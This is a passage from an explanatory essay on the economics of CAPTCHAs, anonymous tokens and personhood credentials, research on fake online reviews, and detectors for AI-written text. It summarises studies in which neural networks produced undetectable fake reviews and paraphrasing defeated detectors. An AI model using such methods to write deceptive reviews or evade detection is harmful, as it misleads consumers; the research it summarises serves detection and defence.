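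At these prices, writing software to solve CAPTCHAs wasn't worthwhile. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program that solved 30% of one type of CAPTCHA would need more than 65 million attempts before it was cheaper than paying workers 50 cents per thousand. The website would probably change its CAPTCHA long before that. They observed that in most security contests the attacker produces new examples and the defender has the harder job of recognising them. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, and in 2010 the researchers thought that careful websites had largely won the contest against software. That advantage has shrunk now that general models can attempt a new puzzle without anyone writing a new program for it.

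Even an accurate CAPTCHA can't screen out hired workers, because they are human. A passage quoted in the blog post *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010) therefore describes a CAPTCHA as an economic obstacle that adds friction to the attacker's business. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, likewise describes it as a cost imposed on anyone who works at machine speed. In January 2012 the going rate was still 70 cents to $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved, according to Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012).

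At $1 per thousand, each CAPTCHA solution costs a tenth of a cent. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how much they can do with one solution. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $7.86 per million messages, so a spammer who needs a CAPTCHA for each new email account must send about 127 messages from it to earn back the fee. If the provider closes spam accounts sooner than that, the fee alone makes the spam unprofitable. If accounts last for 10,000 messages, the CAPTCHA adds only ten cents to the cost of a million messages, and spam still pays. CAPTCHAs and the behavioural checks that identify spam accounts are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

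The fee does almost nothing to protect more valuable targets. A tenth of a cent won't deter a ticket tout who expects to make $50 on a concert ticket. Someone who tries stolen passwords on another site, and succeeds once in a hundred attempts, pays ten cents for each account. Krebs on Security (2012) called CAPTCHAs ineffective against automated sign-ups and spam comments as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. That is too strong for the least profitable spam, which a tenth of a cent per comment could easily make unprofitable.

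The photo puzzles took people 15 to 26 seconds. If an honest visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, each puzzle takes 6 to 11 cents' worth of it, roughly 60 to 110 times what a spammer pays a worker to do the same puzzle.

### Invisible scores

In 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle. It tracks how a visitor uses the site and scores them from 0 (probably a program) to 1 (probably a person). The site's owner decides what to do with the score, and might ask anyone below 0.5 to confirm an email address.

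Scoring visitors in the background takes most people no time, but it requires more of their data, which Google's software has to run on many pages to collect. Errors are also harder to notice, because someone with a low score may only find that a purchase doesn't go through, while someone who fails a photo puzzle knows it and gets another. Plesner and colleagues warn that people without a convincing browsing history could be locked out of important services, which is why many sites fall back on the older puzzles. Those most at risk include people who delete their cookies or hide their network address to protect their privacy.

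### Vouching for the device

Another approach is to have a third party vouch for the visitor. In device attestation, a chip in a phone or computer uses a secret key to prove to the manufacturer that the device is genuine and its software is unaltered. The manufacturer can then confirm this to a website. A naive version would give websites a serial number they could use to track people across the web.

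In 2018, Alex Davidson and colleagues published Privacy Pass, which they designed for people who used the anonymity network Tor or a shared VPN and kept getting CAPTCHAs because others had misused the same IP addresses. A user would solve one CAPTCHA and receive a batch of anonymous tokens to use instead of CAPTCHAs on later visits. The internet's standards body, the IETF, published a general version in 2024.

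One version uses blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a token without seeing it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show how the method works. Suppose the issuer has announced that a signature is valid if its cube, divided by 55, leaves the token as the remainder. With numbers of realistic size, only the issuer, who has a secret key, can find such signatures.

1. The browser picks a token, 2, and a random number, 7. The cube of 7 is 343, which leaves 13 when divided by 55. The browser multiplies 13 by the token and sends the result, 26, to the issuer.
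2. The issuer checks that the user has solved a CAPTCHA or has a genuine device. It then signs 26 and returns 16, whose cube leaves 26.
3. The browser removes the effect of the 7 by multiplying by 8, because 7 × 8 is 56, which leaves 1. This gives 128, which leaves 18.
4. To redeem the token, the browser shows a website the token 2 and the signature 18. The cube of 18 is 5,832, which leaves 2, so the signature is valid. The website records the token as spent.

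The issuer saw only 26 and 16, and the website saw only 2 and 18. Because the 7 was random and the browser kept it secret, the issuer and the website can't match their records even if they compare them. Apple has built a form of this into iPhones and Macs since 2022. Apple checks the device, and companies such as Cloudflare issue the tokens.

A token shows that a real device was involved, but not that a person was, and anyone can buy a device. Suppose a used phone costs $100, lasts a year and can collect 1,000 tokens a day. Its tokens would cost about 27 cents per thousand, less than human solvers charged. With a limit of ten a day, they would cost $27 per thousand, and few ordinary users would run out if websites asked for tokens only at sign-up. The limit therefore does more than the cryptography to keep bulk abuse expensive.

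People without an approved device can usually still get a CAPTCHA instead, but some fear that websites will stop offering one. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let a website ask a browser for a signed statement that its software was trustworthy, issued by a company such as the maker of the operating system. Mozilla and other critics objected that websites could use this to shut out modified or unfamiliar browsers, and that a few large companies would decide which software could use the web. Google had suggested withholding the statement from a small share of visits at random, so that websites couldn't insist on it. But websites would then also have to admit any program that claimed its statement had been withheld. Google dropped the proposal that November in favour of a narrower one for media inside Android apps.

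Work on the idea continues. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (June 2026) reported that Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify were developing a protocol to deal with bots without CAPTCHAs and planned to submit it as a standard. Mozilla's involvement suggests that the objection was more to giving websites that much control over browsers than to vouching itself.

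### Puzzles for computers, and signatures for bots

AI companies' programs copy pages from many small websites so often that they overload the servers. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, which makes each new visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before it can load a page. At a typical setting, the puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts, and solving it gives the browser access for a week.

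Solving these puzzles costs very little. A processor core that makes two million attempts a second could earn a million passes in about nine hours. At five cents an hour for the core, that is under 50 cents, compared with $1,000 for a million CAPTCHAs at the 2010 price. Anubis has nevertheless helped some sites, probably because many copying programs, unlike browsers, didn't run the code on a page or keep the pass. Their makers can fix that. Iaso described the puzzle as a placeholder until there were better ways of recognising automated browsers. It also slows down old phones the most and shuts out people who turn off JavaScript, which the puzzle needs to run.

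Websites welcome some programs, including search engines' crawlers and, increasingly, agents that shop or book travel for someone. 심 describes a shift from blocking robots to checking what an AI has permission to do. In 2025, Cloudflare and others began to promote Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which a bot's operator signs each request with a secret key, as a mail server signs email under DKIM. A website can then check who runs the bot and decide whether to let it in.

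Signing makes it hard to impersonate a well-known bot and lets a website keep a record for each operator. It doesn't identify bots whose operators don't sign. A website could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but it would first have to distinguish that traffic from people, which is the problem CAPTCHAs were meant to solve. Websites may also treat a small developer with an unknown key no better than a spammer.

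### One credential per person

The most ambitious replacement for CAPTCHAs would have people prove once, offline or through biometrics, that they are real. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential, which they could use on any website without revealing their name. Each website would see its own pseudonym for that person, and the pseudonym would stay the same on every visit. Someone banned from a forum therefore couldn't return under a new pseudonym from the same issuer. Because pseudonyms would differ between websites, the forum and a bank couldn't discover that they had a user in common.

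This makes a ban harder to evade, because a person can't easily pose as a second person. With every earlier method, a ban costs a spammer almost nothing, since they can buy another CAPTCHA solution or device token for a little money.

World ID, the best-known attempt, was backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It uses a device called an Orb to photograph people's irises and check that they haven't enrolled before. *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, by Agrawal, whose company sells a competing product, credits the project with popularising the idea. Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered a halt in 2024. The project says it doesn't keep the photographs and that websites never see the iris data. But people have to trust those claims when they enrol, and they can't replace their irises if something goes wrong.

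Scale also makes errors more likely, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it wrongly matched two different people once in a trillion comparisons, then with a billion people enrolled it would reject about one newcomer in a thousand as a duplicate. A government issuer could rely on its existing records instead, but many people have no official documents, and some have good reason not to want a government deciding whether they can use the internet. Adler and colleagues wanted several issuers for this reason, although each additional issuer gives an attacker another credential per person.

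Resale is harder to prevent. People were reportedly selling verified World accounts for around $30 in 2023. If a spammer can use one to open a single account on each of a hundred websites, each of those accounts costs 30 cents, which is 300 times the price of a solved CAPTCHA. That price would stop most bulk spam, though not a well-funded propaganda campaign. Regular checks that the original holder still controls the credential would raise the price, but everyone else would have to visit the issuer more often.

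This is probably too much for most websites to ask of visitors. Anonymous tokens with a low daily limit, plus an alternative for people without an approved device, would deter much of the same abuse without a global iris database. Personhood credentials make more sense where each person must count only once, as in an online vote. They are much less useful for finding out who wrote a text, since a verified person can paste in a chatbot's answer.

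## Fake reviews, 2004 to 2026

In February 2004 an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed who had written its anonymous book reviews. Some of the reviewers were the books' own authors and publishers, as Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier recount in *Promotional Reviews* (2014).

Fake reviews resemble AI-written text more closely than email or search spam does. A fake review is short, ordinary prose with no links or hidden keywords. Most people can recognize spam, but often only the person who wrote a fake review and whoever paid for it know that it is fake. Researchers therefore have few reliable examples for training a detector or measuring its errors.

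### Copies as a stand-in for fakes

Jindal and Liu (2008) made the first study of fake reviews, *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, using 5.8 million Amazon reviews they had collected in 2006. They read a large number of the reviews but couldn't reliably tell which were fake, so they looked for duplicates. They counted two reviews as duplicates if they shared at least 90% of their pairs of neighbouring words. About 55,000 reviews, or 1%, were suspicious duplicates. In most cases, one account had posted the same text about different products.

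They then trained a model to distinguish duplicates from other reviews of manufactured goods, using features such as the star rating, the reviewer's history and the product's price. Given one duplicate and one other review, the model rated the duplicate as more suspicious 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 63% using only features of the text, such as the share of capitals or of words like "great" and "poor", and 72.5% using only the reviewer's history. Advertisements and other irrelevant posts, which people could label by hand, were much easier to detect, at 98.7% with all the features and 90% with text alone.

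Someone who pastes the same review onto ten products is probably not a typical cheat, so these results may not apply to cheats who are more careful. Jindal and Liu checked whether the model also picked out suspicious reviews that weren't duplicates. It did best on reviews by people who had rated several products of one brand well below average. The tenth of reviews that the model ranked as most suspicious contained 44% of the reviews by these people, but some of them may have really disliked the brand.

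### Ninety per cent in the laboratory

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues commissioned fake reviews because they lacked examples to study. They paid 400 online workers a dollar each to imagine working for a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review as if they had been guests. The reviews covered 20 popular Chicago hotels. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, leaving out those by first-time reviewers, which were more likely to be fake.

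Three students judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake, and got 62%, 57% and 53% right. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. A program that learned from single words, word pairs and some psychological word categories got 89.8% right on reviews of hotels it had not seen in training.

The program relied on understandable clues. Genuine guests wrote about the bathroom, floor, location and price. The hired writers had probably never seen the rooms, so they wrote about their husbands, vacations and luxury, and used "I" more often. Ott and colleagues suggested that inventing a stay is a bit like writing fiction, and that liars have trouble making up details of physical space.

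### Two thirds on Yelp

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, has filtered suspicious reviews since 2005 and let people see the ones it filtered out. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues used the filtered reviews as examples of real-world fake reviews in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013). They collected about 64,000 reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, of which Yelp had filtered 14%, and tested detection programs on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews.

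| Examples used for training | Reviews tested | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned hotel fakes | Commissioned hotel fakes | Words | 89% |
| Yelp's filtered hotel reviews | Yelp's filtered hotel reviews | Words | 64% |
| Yelp's filtered hotel reviews | Yelp's filtered hotel reviews | Behaviour | 83% |
| Yelp's filtered hotel reviews | Yelp's filtered hotel reviews | Both | 85% |
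| Commissioned hotel fakes | Yelp's filtered reviews of the same hotels | Words | 53% |

For restaurants, words alone gave 68% and the combination gave 86%. The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use a laboratory detector on a real website. The program that had done so well on commissioned fakes was barely better than chance on Yelp, even for the same 20 hotels.

The behavioural evidence consisted of five facts about each reviewer: the most reviews they had posted in a day, the share that were positive, their average length, how far their ratings differed from other people's, and how similar their reviews were to one another. Three quarters of the people whose reviews Yelp had filtered had posted at least six reviews in one day. Among other reviewers, 90% had never posted more than three in a day.

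The laboratory result didn't transfer partly because the hired writers had little reason to do the job well. They spent eight minutes on average, earned a dollar whether or not the review would have fooled anyone, and knew little about the hotel, whereas a hotel manager who writes a fake review knows the building's layout. Mayzlin and colleagues made this objection too, and doubted that such clues would last once cheats had an incentive to imitate honest guests. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck, an economist who studies the trade, likewise says that fake-review writers get paid only if their reviews pass the filter, so they write something that sounds authentic.

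Mukherjee and colleagues measured the difference in vocabulary directly. On a scale where 0 means that two sets of reviews use every word equally often and 1 means that they have no words in common, commissioned and genuine reviews scored 0.27, while Yelp's filtered and unfiltered hotel reviews scored 0.12. The filtered reviews overused a few words, such as "nice", "deal" and "comfort", but any one review contained too few of these words for them to be much help.

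The other reason for the behavioural result is how it was measured. Nobody knew which Yelp reviews were fake, so the 86% measures agreement with Yelp's secret filter. If that filter relies mainly on behaviour, a program that uses behaviour will match its decisions whether or not they are right. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not remove it, by leaving out signals that filtering itself changes, such as how many "useful" votes a reviewer receives. The result is good evidence of how Yelp's filter works, but weaker evidence that the filter is accurate.

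Even the laboratory accuracy would have been too low for many uses. If 14% of a site's reviews are fake and a detector is right 89.8% of the time on both fake and genuine reviews, about four in ten of the reviews it flags will be genuine. Yelp limits the damage by moving most of the reviews it suspects to a separate page instead of deleting them, much as an email provider uses a junk folder.

### Who cheats

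Economists have studied fake reviews without deciding whether any particular one was fake. Mayzlin and colleagues compared TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews of 2,931 American hotels in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night through the site in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore required at least booking a room and paying with a card in someone's name.

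On average, 25% of a hotel's TripAdvisor reviews gave one or two stars, compared with 15% on Expedia. The two sites may attract different travellers, so the researchers tested whether the gap was wider for hotels whose neighbours had more to gain from cheating. They expected small, independent owners to cheat more than large companies, because a company caught faking a review for one hotel risks the reputation of all its hotels. When an executive at one Irish hotel was found to have solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

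The pattern was as they expected. The gap in bad reviews was 4.7 percentage points wider for a hotel within half a kilometre of an independent competitor than for one with no neighbour. The gap was 2.5 points narrower if the competitor belonged to an owner of many hotels. An average hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews had about six more fake negative reviews if it had an independent neighbour with a small owner. A small independent hotel had about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner.

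The negative reviews are better evidence of fakes than the positive ones. TripAdvisor's users might just like independent hotels more than Expedia's do, which would explain the extra five-star reviews. It is much harder to see why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. But the method measures only differences between kinds of hotel, so it can't give the total number of fakes. If every hotel on TripAdvisor had bought ten fake reviews, the comparison would not have detected them.

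Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, found similar incentives among restaurants on Yelp, which had filtered about 16% of their reviews. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had just received bad ones. Chains cheated less, and restaurants facing more competition received more fake negative reviews. These results treat Yelp's filtered reviews as fake, so they have the same weakness as the Yelp accuracy figures. But data on businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting supported the main findings.

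### Buying reviews on Facebook

The best evidence about the trade comes from people who watched sellers buy reviews. Research assistants for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, each with 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

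A seller would show a picture of a product, and a group member would buy it on Amazon and post a five-star review. The seller would then refund the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid the reviewer extra, about $6 on average. Sellers wanted Americans who had written reviews before, and encouraged them to write at length and add photos.

Sherry He and colleagues tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited paid reviewers. In the weeks after recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews almost doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The paid reviewers bought some of those extra units. But a temporary change in Amazon's policy on fake reviews allowed the researchers to isolate the effect of manipulation on sales, and they found it was large.

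Sellers buy fake reviews partly because one extra sale can pay for a review. Suppose a product sells for $33, costs $10 to make and deliver, and Amazon keeps $5 of each sale. An ordinary sale earns the seller $18. A fake review costs $15, because the seller refunds $33, receives $28 from Amazon and gives away a $10 product. That is far more than email spam costs, but a higher place in Amazon's search results is worth a lot to the seller.

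Sellers don't seem to use fake reviews mainly to get good but unknown products noticed, a use that could in theory benefit buyers. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were recruiting in their first month on Amazon. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for younger products. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less.

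### Following the reviewers

The same list of products gave researchers direct knowledge of who had paid for reviews, which earlier studies lacked. *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used the list to look for buyers of fake reviews by linking any two products that the same person had reviewed. Products with purchased reviews formed tight clusters, because their sellers were hiring reviewers from the same groups.

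A rough calculation shows how strong a signal shared reviewers can be. Suppose 1,500 products each get reviews from 50 people hired at random from a pool of 16,000. Any two products will share only 0.16 reviewers on average, but the 50 people who reviewed one product will have written about 234 reviews for the others. If those 50 were instead a random sample of the 6.1 million people who review Amazon's home and kitchen goods, they would be expected to have written less than one.

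A seller can improve the wording of a review for free. To avoid the cluster, though, the seller has to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers, and the Facebook groups are useful because they supply people who do. According to He and colleagues, this makes evasion difficult. The method also works without a list of known buyers, since a program can look for the clusters directly. In the home and kitchen department, with 65,000 products, it flagged about 1,500, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The researchers' own model then rated a large share of these as likely buyers of fake reviews, which is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation.

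### Reviews written by machines

Language models could write passable reviews several years before ChatGPT. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues trained a neural network on Yelp reviews. The network drafted a review, and a second step replaced some nouns with ones that suited the business, so that a review of a noodle bar would not mention pizza. The best statistical detectors of the time could not distinguish the finished reviews from real ones. A program could also post them slowly, which would avoid the bursts of reviews that often expose hired writers.

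Yao and colleagues proposed a defence based on small statistical differences between the network's output and human writing, which arose because the network learned only an approximation of its training examples. An attacker could reduce these differences with a bigger network, but they calculated that this would cost more than it was worth. That calculation depended on attackers paying to train their own models. Two years later, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) described a method that used a public model and needed little skill. An attacker could give the model a whole real review as a starting point, generate many new ones, and discard any whose sentiment didn't match the original's. Eighty people who tried to pick out the fakes did little better than guessing.

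Newer language models have not made fake reviews easier to spot. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to distinguish real product reviews from AI-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Language models did no better, and some did worse. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones. The participants had only the text, as do most readers who want to know whether an essay is AI-written. Purpose-built detectors may do better than general chatbots, but showing this would require testing them on reviews that someone has tried to disguise.

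AI makes the most difference on sites where anyone can post. On Amazon, a seller who uses it to save a reviewer ten minutes of typing still has to refund the $33 and find someone with a suitable account. On an open site, a fake reviewer may need only an email address, so a program that writes a thousand different reviews removes most of the remaining work.

### What a verified purchase proves

Amazon marks a review "Verified Purchase" when its records show that the reviewer's account bought the product. The label is a form of provenance, and it is usually accurate, but it doesn't show whether the seller refunded the reviewer through PayPal a week later. Schnell's warning that a valid signed record may still leave out part of the history also applies here.

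Sellers have other ways around the label. Some attach a new product to an old listing so that it appears with the old product's reviews, which real buyers wrote. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained $600,000 from Bountiful, a maker of vitamins and supplements, over this practice. Others send cheap parcels to strangers who never ordered them, which creates a purchase that someone can then use to post a fake review.

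The label also ties reviews to identities, since a buyer needs an account, a means of payment and a delivery address. This makes it harder for one person to pose as a hundred. But it mostly constrains the reviewer, while the seller gets most of the benefit. If Amazon closes the account of someone who reviewed 40 products for refunds, the 40 sellers can hire somebody else. TripAdvisor's action against the Irish hotel group was better targeted, because it penalised the business that stood to gain.

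Some evidence suggests that the verified-purchase label helps a little. Overgoor and Tosyali, in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, looked for groups of reviewers and products that seemed to come from organised recruiting. Nearly one in five of Amazon's five-star reviews from 2023 belonged to such a group, compared with about one in eight of those with a verified purchase, so the share among unverified reviews must have been higher still. Not every review in a suspicious group is fake, but 87 of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews were for products for which the researchers had independently seen recruiting on Facebook.

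Requiring a purchase also excludes honest reviewers who bought the product elsewhere or received it as a gift. The average hotel in the 2011 comparison had 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on TripAdvisor, though TripAdvisor's popularity must account for some of that difference. A purchase also doesn't show who wrote the text. When the detection company Pangram checked about 30,000 Amazon reviews in 2025, it classified 3% as AI-written, and 93% of those had the verified label. Some were probably from real customers who had asked a chatbot to write up their opinion.

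Verifying purchases is still worthwhile for a shop that handles the sale itself, because it raises the price of a fake review from almost nothing to several dollars and creates the account and purchase records that network analysis needs. But a verified-purchase label gives readers only weak evidence that a review is honest.

### What removal counts leave out

Review sites publish large numbers to show that they are dealing with the problem. For 2024, four of them reported:

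| Site | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Suspected fake reviews blocked | More than 275 million |
| Google | Reviews blocked or removed for breaking its rules | More than 240 million |
| Trustpilot | Fake reviews removed | 4.5 million, about 7% of those submitted |
| Tripadvisor | Fake reviews blocked or removed | 2.7 million, about 9% of those submitted |

Yelp reports that its software recommends about three quarters of all the reviews the site has received. The others are on a separate page or have been taken down, and some of them are probably honest reviews by people Yelp knows too little about.

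The counts in the table aren't comparable, because Google's includes abuse and off-topic rants as well as fakes. More importantly, none of them gives a detection rate. Amazon would publish the same figure of 275 million blocked fake reviews whether it missed 3 million and caught 99% of them, or missed 275 million and caught half.

Trends are no easier to interpret. Amazon's count of blocked reviews was more than 200 million in 2022 and 250 million in 2023. Fraudsters may have tried more often, Amazon may have got better at catching them, or it may have lowered its threshold and blocked more honest customers. To tell which, an outsider would need to check a random sample of published reviews against something other than Amazon's own filter, as the Facebook studies did for a small part of the site. Without such checks, nobody can tell whether error rates are stable, as they must be if the contest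 is settled. RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews* reports Amazon's claim that more than 12,000 of its employees look for fraud.

### Laws against fake reviews

Fake reviews were already illegal in many places as a form of deception, but regulators often had no quick way to fine a business for a first offence. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 allows penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and it explicitly mentions AI-generated ones. It also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers the Facebook refunds. A business is liable if it knew or should have known what it was doing, but a website generally isn't liable for merely hosting other people's reviews.

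The rule doesn't forbid real customers from using a chatbot. As with Google's policy on mass-produced web pages, the offence doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote the text. An investigator can prove the offence with payment records and messages, without an AI-text detector.

In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule. The same month it withdrew an order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had offered to generate detailed customer reviews from very little input. The 2024 complaint had treated the tool itself as a means of deception. The FTC now concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. People who post fake reviews remain liable, but they are more numerous and harder to find than the companies that sell the software, and sellers based abroad are even harder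 to fine.

Britain puts more of the burden on websites. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Before it used these powers, it obtained a commitment from Google to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught boosting their ratings and to suspend new reviews for them. In June 2025, Amazon made commitments that include penalties for sellers who reuse reviews from other products. Unlike closing a reviewer's account, these measures penalize the business that gains from a fake review.

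## Detectors for AI-written text, 2019 to 2026

Mail providers and review sites came to rely on what they knew about the sender. Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote an essay usually has only the essay, so detectors for AI-written text judge it by its words, as Graham's spam filter did. They need no help from the company whose model may have produced the text, whereas a watermark works only if that company adds one. In 2026 some researchers reported that these detectors made almost no mistakes, while others reported that they were unfit for serious use. Both groups had good evidence, and they disagreed mainly because some had tested text pasted straight from a chatbot and others had tested text that someone had tried to disguise.

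### Scoring text by how predictable it is

A language model mostly generates words to which it assigns a high probability, and other language models tend to assign those words a high probability too. GLTR, a tool that Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush released in 2019, colours each word by its rank in a model's list of likely next words. Human writers used more low-ranked words. In the tool's first test, people caught 72% of machine-written texts with the colours, up from 54% without them.

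Many early detectors scored text by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to the words. If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people also write predictable prose, especially in business letters and lab reports.

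DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues published in January 2023, compares a text with altered copies. The software changes a few words at a time and checks the probability a language model assigns to each copy. Changes to AI text usually lower the probability, because the original wording was already close to the most probable. Changes to human text are more likely to raise it in some copies and lower it in others.

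Binoculars (2024) deals with another difficulty, which is that a detector never sees the request behind a text. Ask a chatbot for a recipe written by a homesick submarine captain, and the result will contain improbable words simply because the topic is odd. Binoculars therefore divides the text's surprise by the amount of surprise that the context would lead one to expect:

score = average surprise of the words in the text / average surprise of the words a second model would have chosen

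The surprise of a word is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the scoring model gives it. Suppose that only four words can follow "The soup was too", and the scoring model gives "hot" a probability of 1/2, "salty" 1/4, and "cold" and "bland" 1/8 each. Their surprise values are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The second model would choose "hot" and "salty" 40% of the time each and the other two 10% each, so the average surprise of its choices is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.8. The score is 1/1.8, or 0.56, if the text has "hot", and 3/1.8, or 1.67, if it has "cold". Binoculars averages both surprise values over the whole text before dividing, and treats a low score as a sign of AI.

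Such a detector doesn't need training on examples, so in principle it works on newly released models, but it depends on AI text being predictable. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models rewrite 92 passages from US federal agencies in the stiff style, full of "Additionally" and "Furthermore", that many readers associate with chatbots. Given one rewrite and one human original, Binoculars rated the rewrite as more machine-like only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On rewrites by 2026 models, it did worse than guessing. The language models in the version tested date from 2023, and they probably would not have predicted such stiff prose.

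### Learning from pairs of texts

A trained detector learns from labelled examples, as Sahami and colleagues' spam filter did, but it uses a neural network instead of word counts. OpenAI released one in 2019 alongside the largest version of its GPT-2 model and reported that it caught about 95% of that model's text. ChatGPT's text was harder to detect. OpenAI's next classifier, launched on 31 January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text in its own evaluation and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Even if AI had written half of the texts it checked, about a quarter of its flags would have been wrong. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) covered 14 tools, none of which reached 80% accuracy.

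Detection is difficult partly because the example texts used to build a detector can differ in ways unrelated to who wrote them. If the human texts come from novels and the AI texts from a chatbot asked about current affairs, a program can separate them by topic. In some collections of scientific text, the line breaks alone are enough. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on 30 measurable features, such as sentence counts and range of vocabulary. On one standard benchmark, the detectors scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. They did much worse on other subjects and other AI models, and the features that mattered most differed between benchmarks.

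Pangram, the detector that has done best in most recent tests, trains on pairs of texts to avoid this. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the company starts with text known to be human and has a language model write a new text on the same topic. Because the topic is the same, the detector has to learn from the way each version is written. The company also has models edit parts of the human originals, so that the detector sees mixed authorship. It then repeatedly searches for human texts that the detector still gets wrong and trains on more like them, which lowers the false positive rate.

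*How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), the company's own account of its detector, describes detection as identifying an author. A chatbot makes thousands of small choices in every text, and its training as a clear and helpful assistant makes those choices consistent. This may explain why text from much better models can still be detected. A model trained only to continue human writing would become more varied, as human writing is, as it improved, but companies also train it to write like an assistant. The weakness of the approach is that each new assistant has its own habits, and the detector needs examples of them.

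### A limit that applies to every detector

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues published a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do from the text alone. The limit depends on the total variation (TV) between human and AI writing. Each source has some probability of producing each possible text, and TV is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

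TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues stated the result in terms of AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Applying the limit on the gap at every possible threshold gives

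AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. According to Schnell, if half the texts are AI-written, the best possible detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time, or 40% when TV is 0.2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

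The theorem applies to any detection method that uses only the text, but it doesn't give the actual value of TV, so it can't establish that detection fails. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models got better at imitating people, and they showed experimentally that paraphrasing made AI text much harder to detect. Neither the forecast nor the experimental result follows from the theorem.

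Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year that a small difference between AI and human writing becomes a large one with enough text. If a certain kind of opening sentence appears in 60% of AI essays and 40% of human ones, and nothing else separates them, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, and a detector that relies on the opening is wrong 40% of the time. If the detector instead takes a majority vote across 25 essays from the same source, it is wrong about 15% of the time. With 101 essays, it is wrong about 2% of the time.

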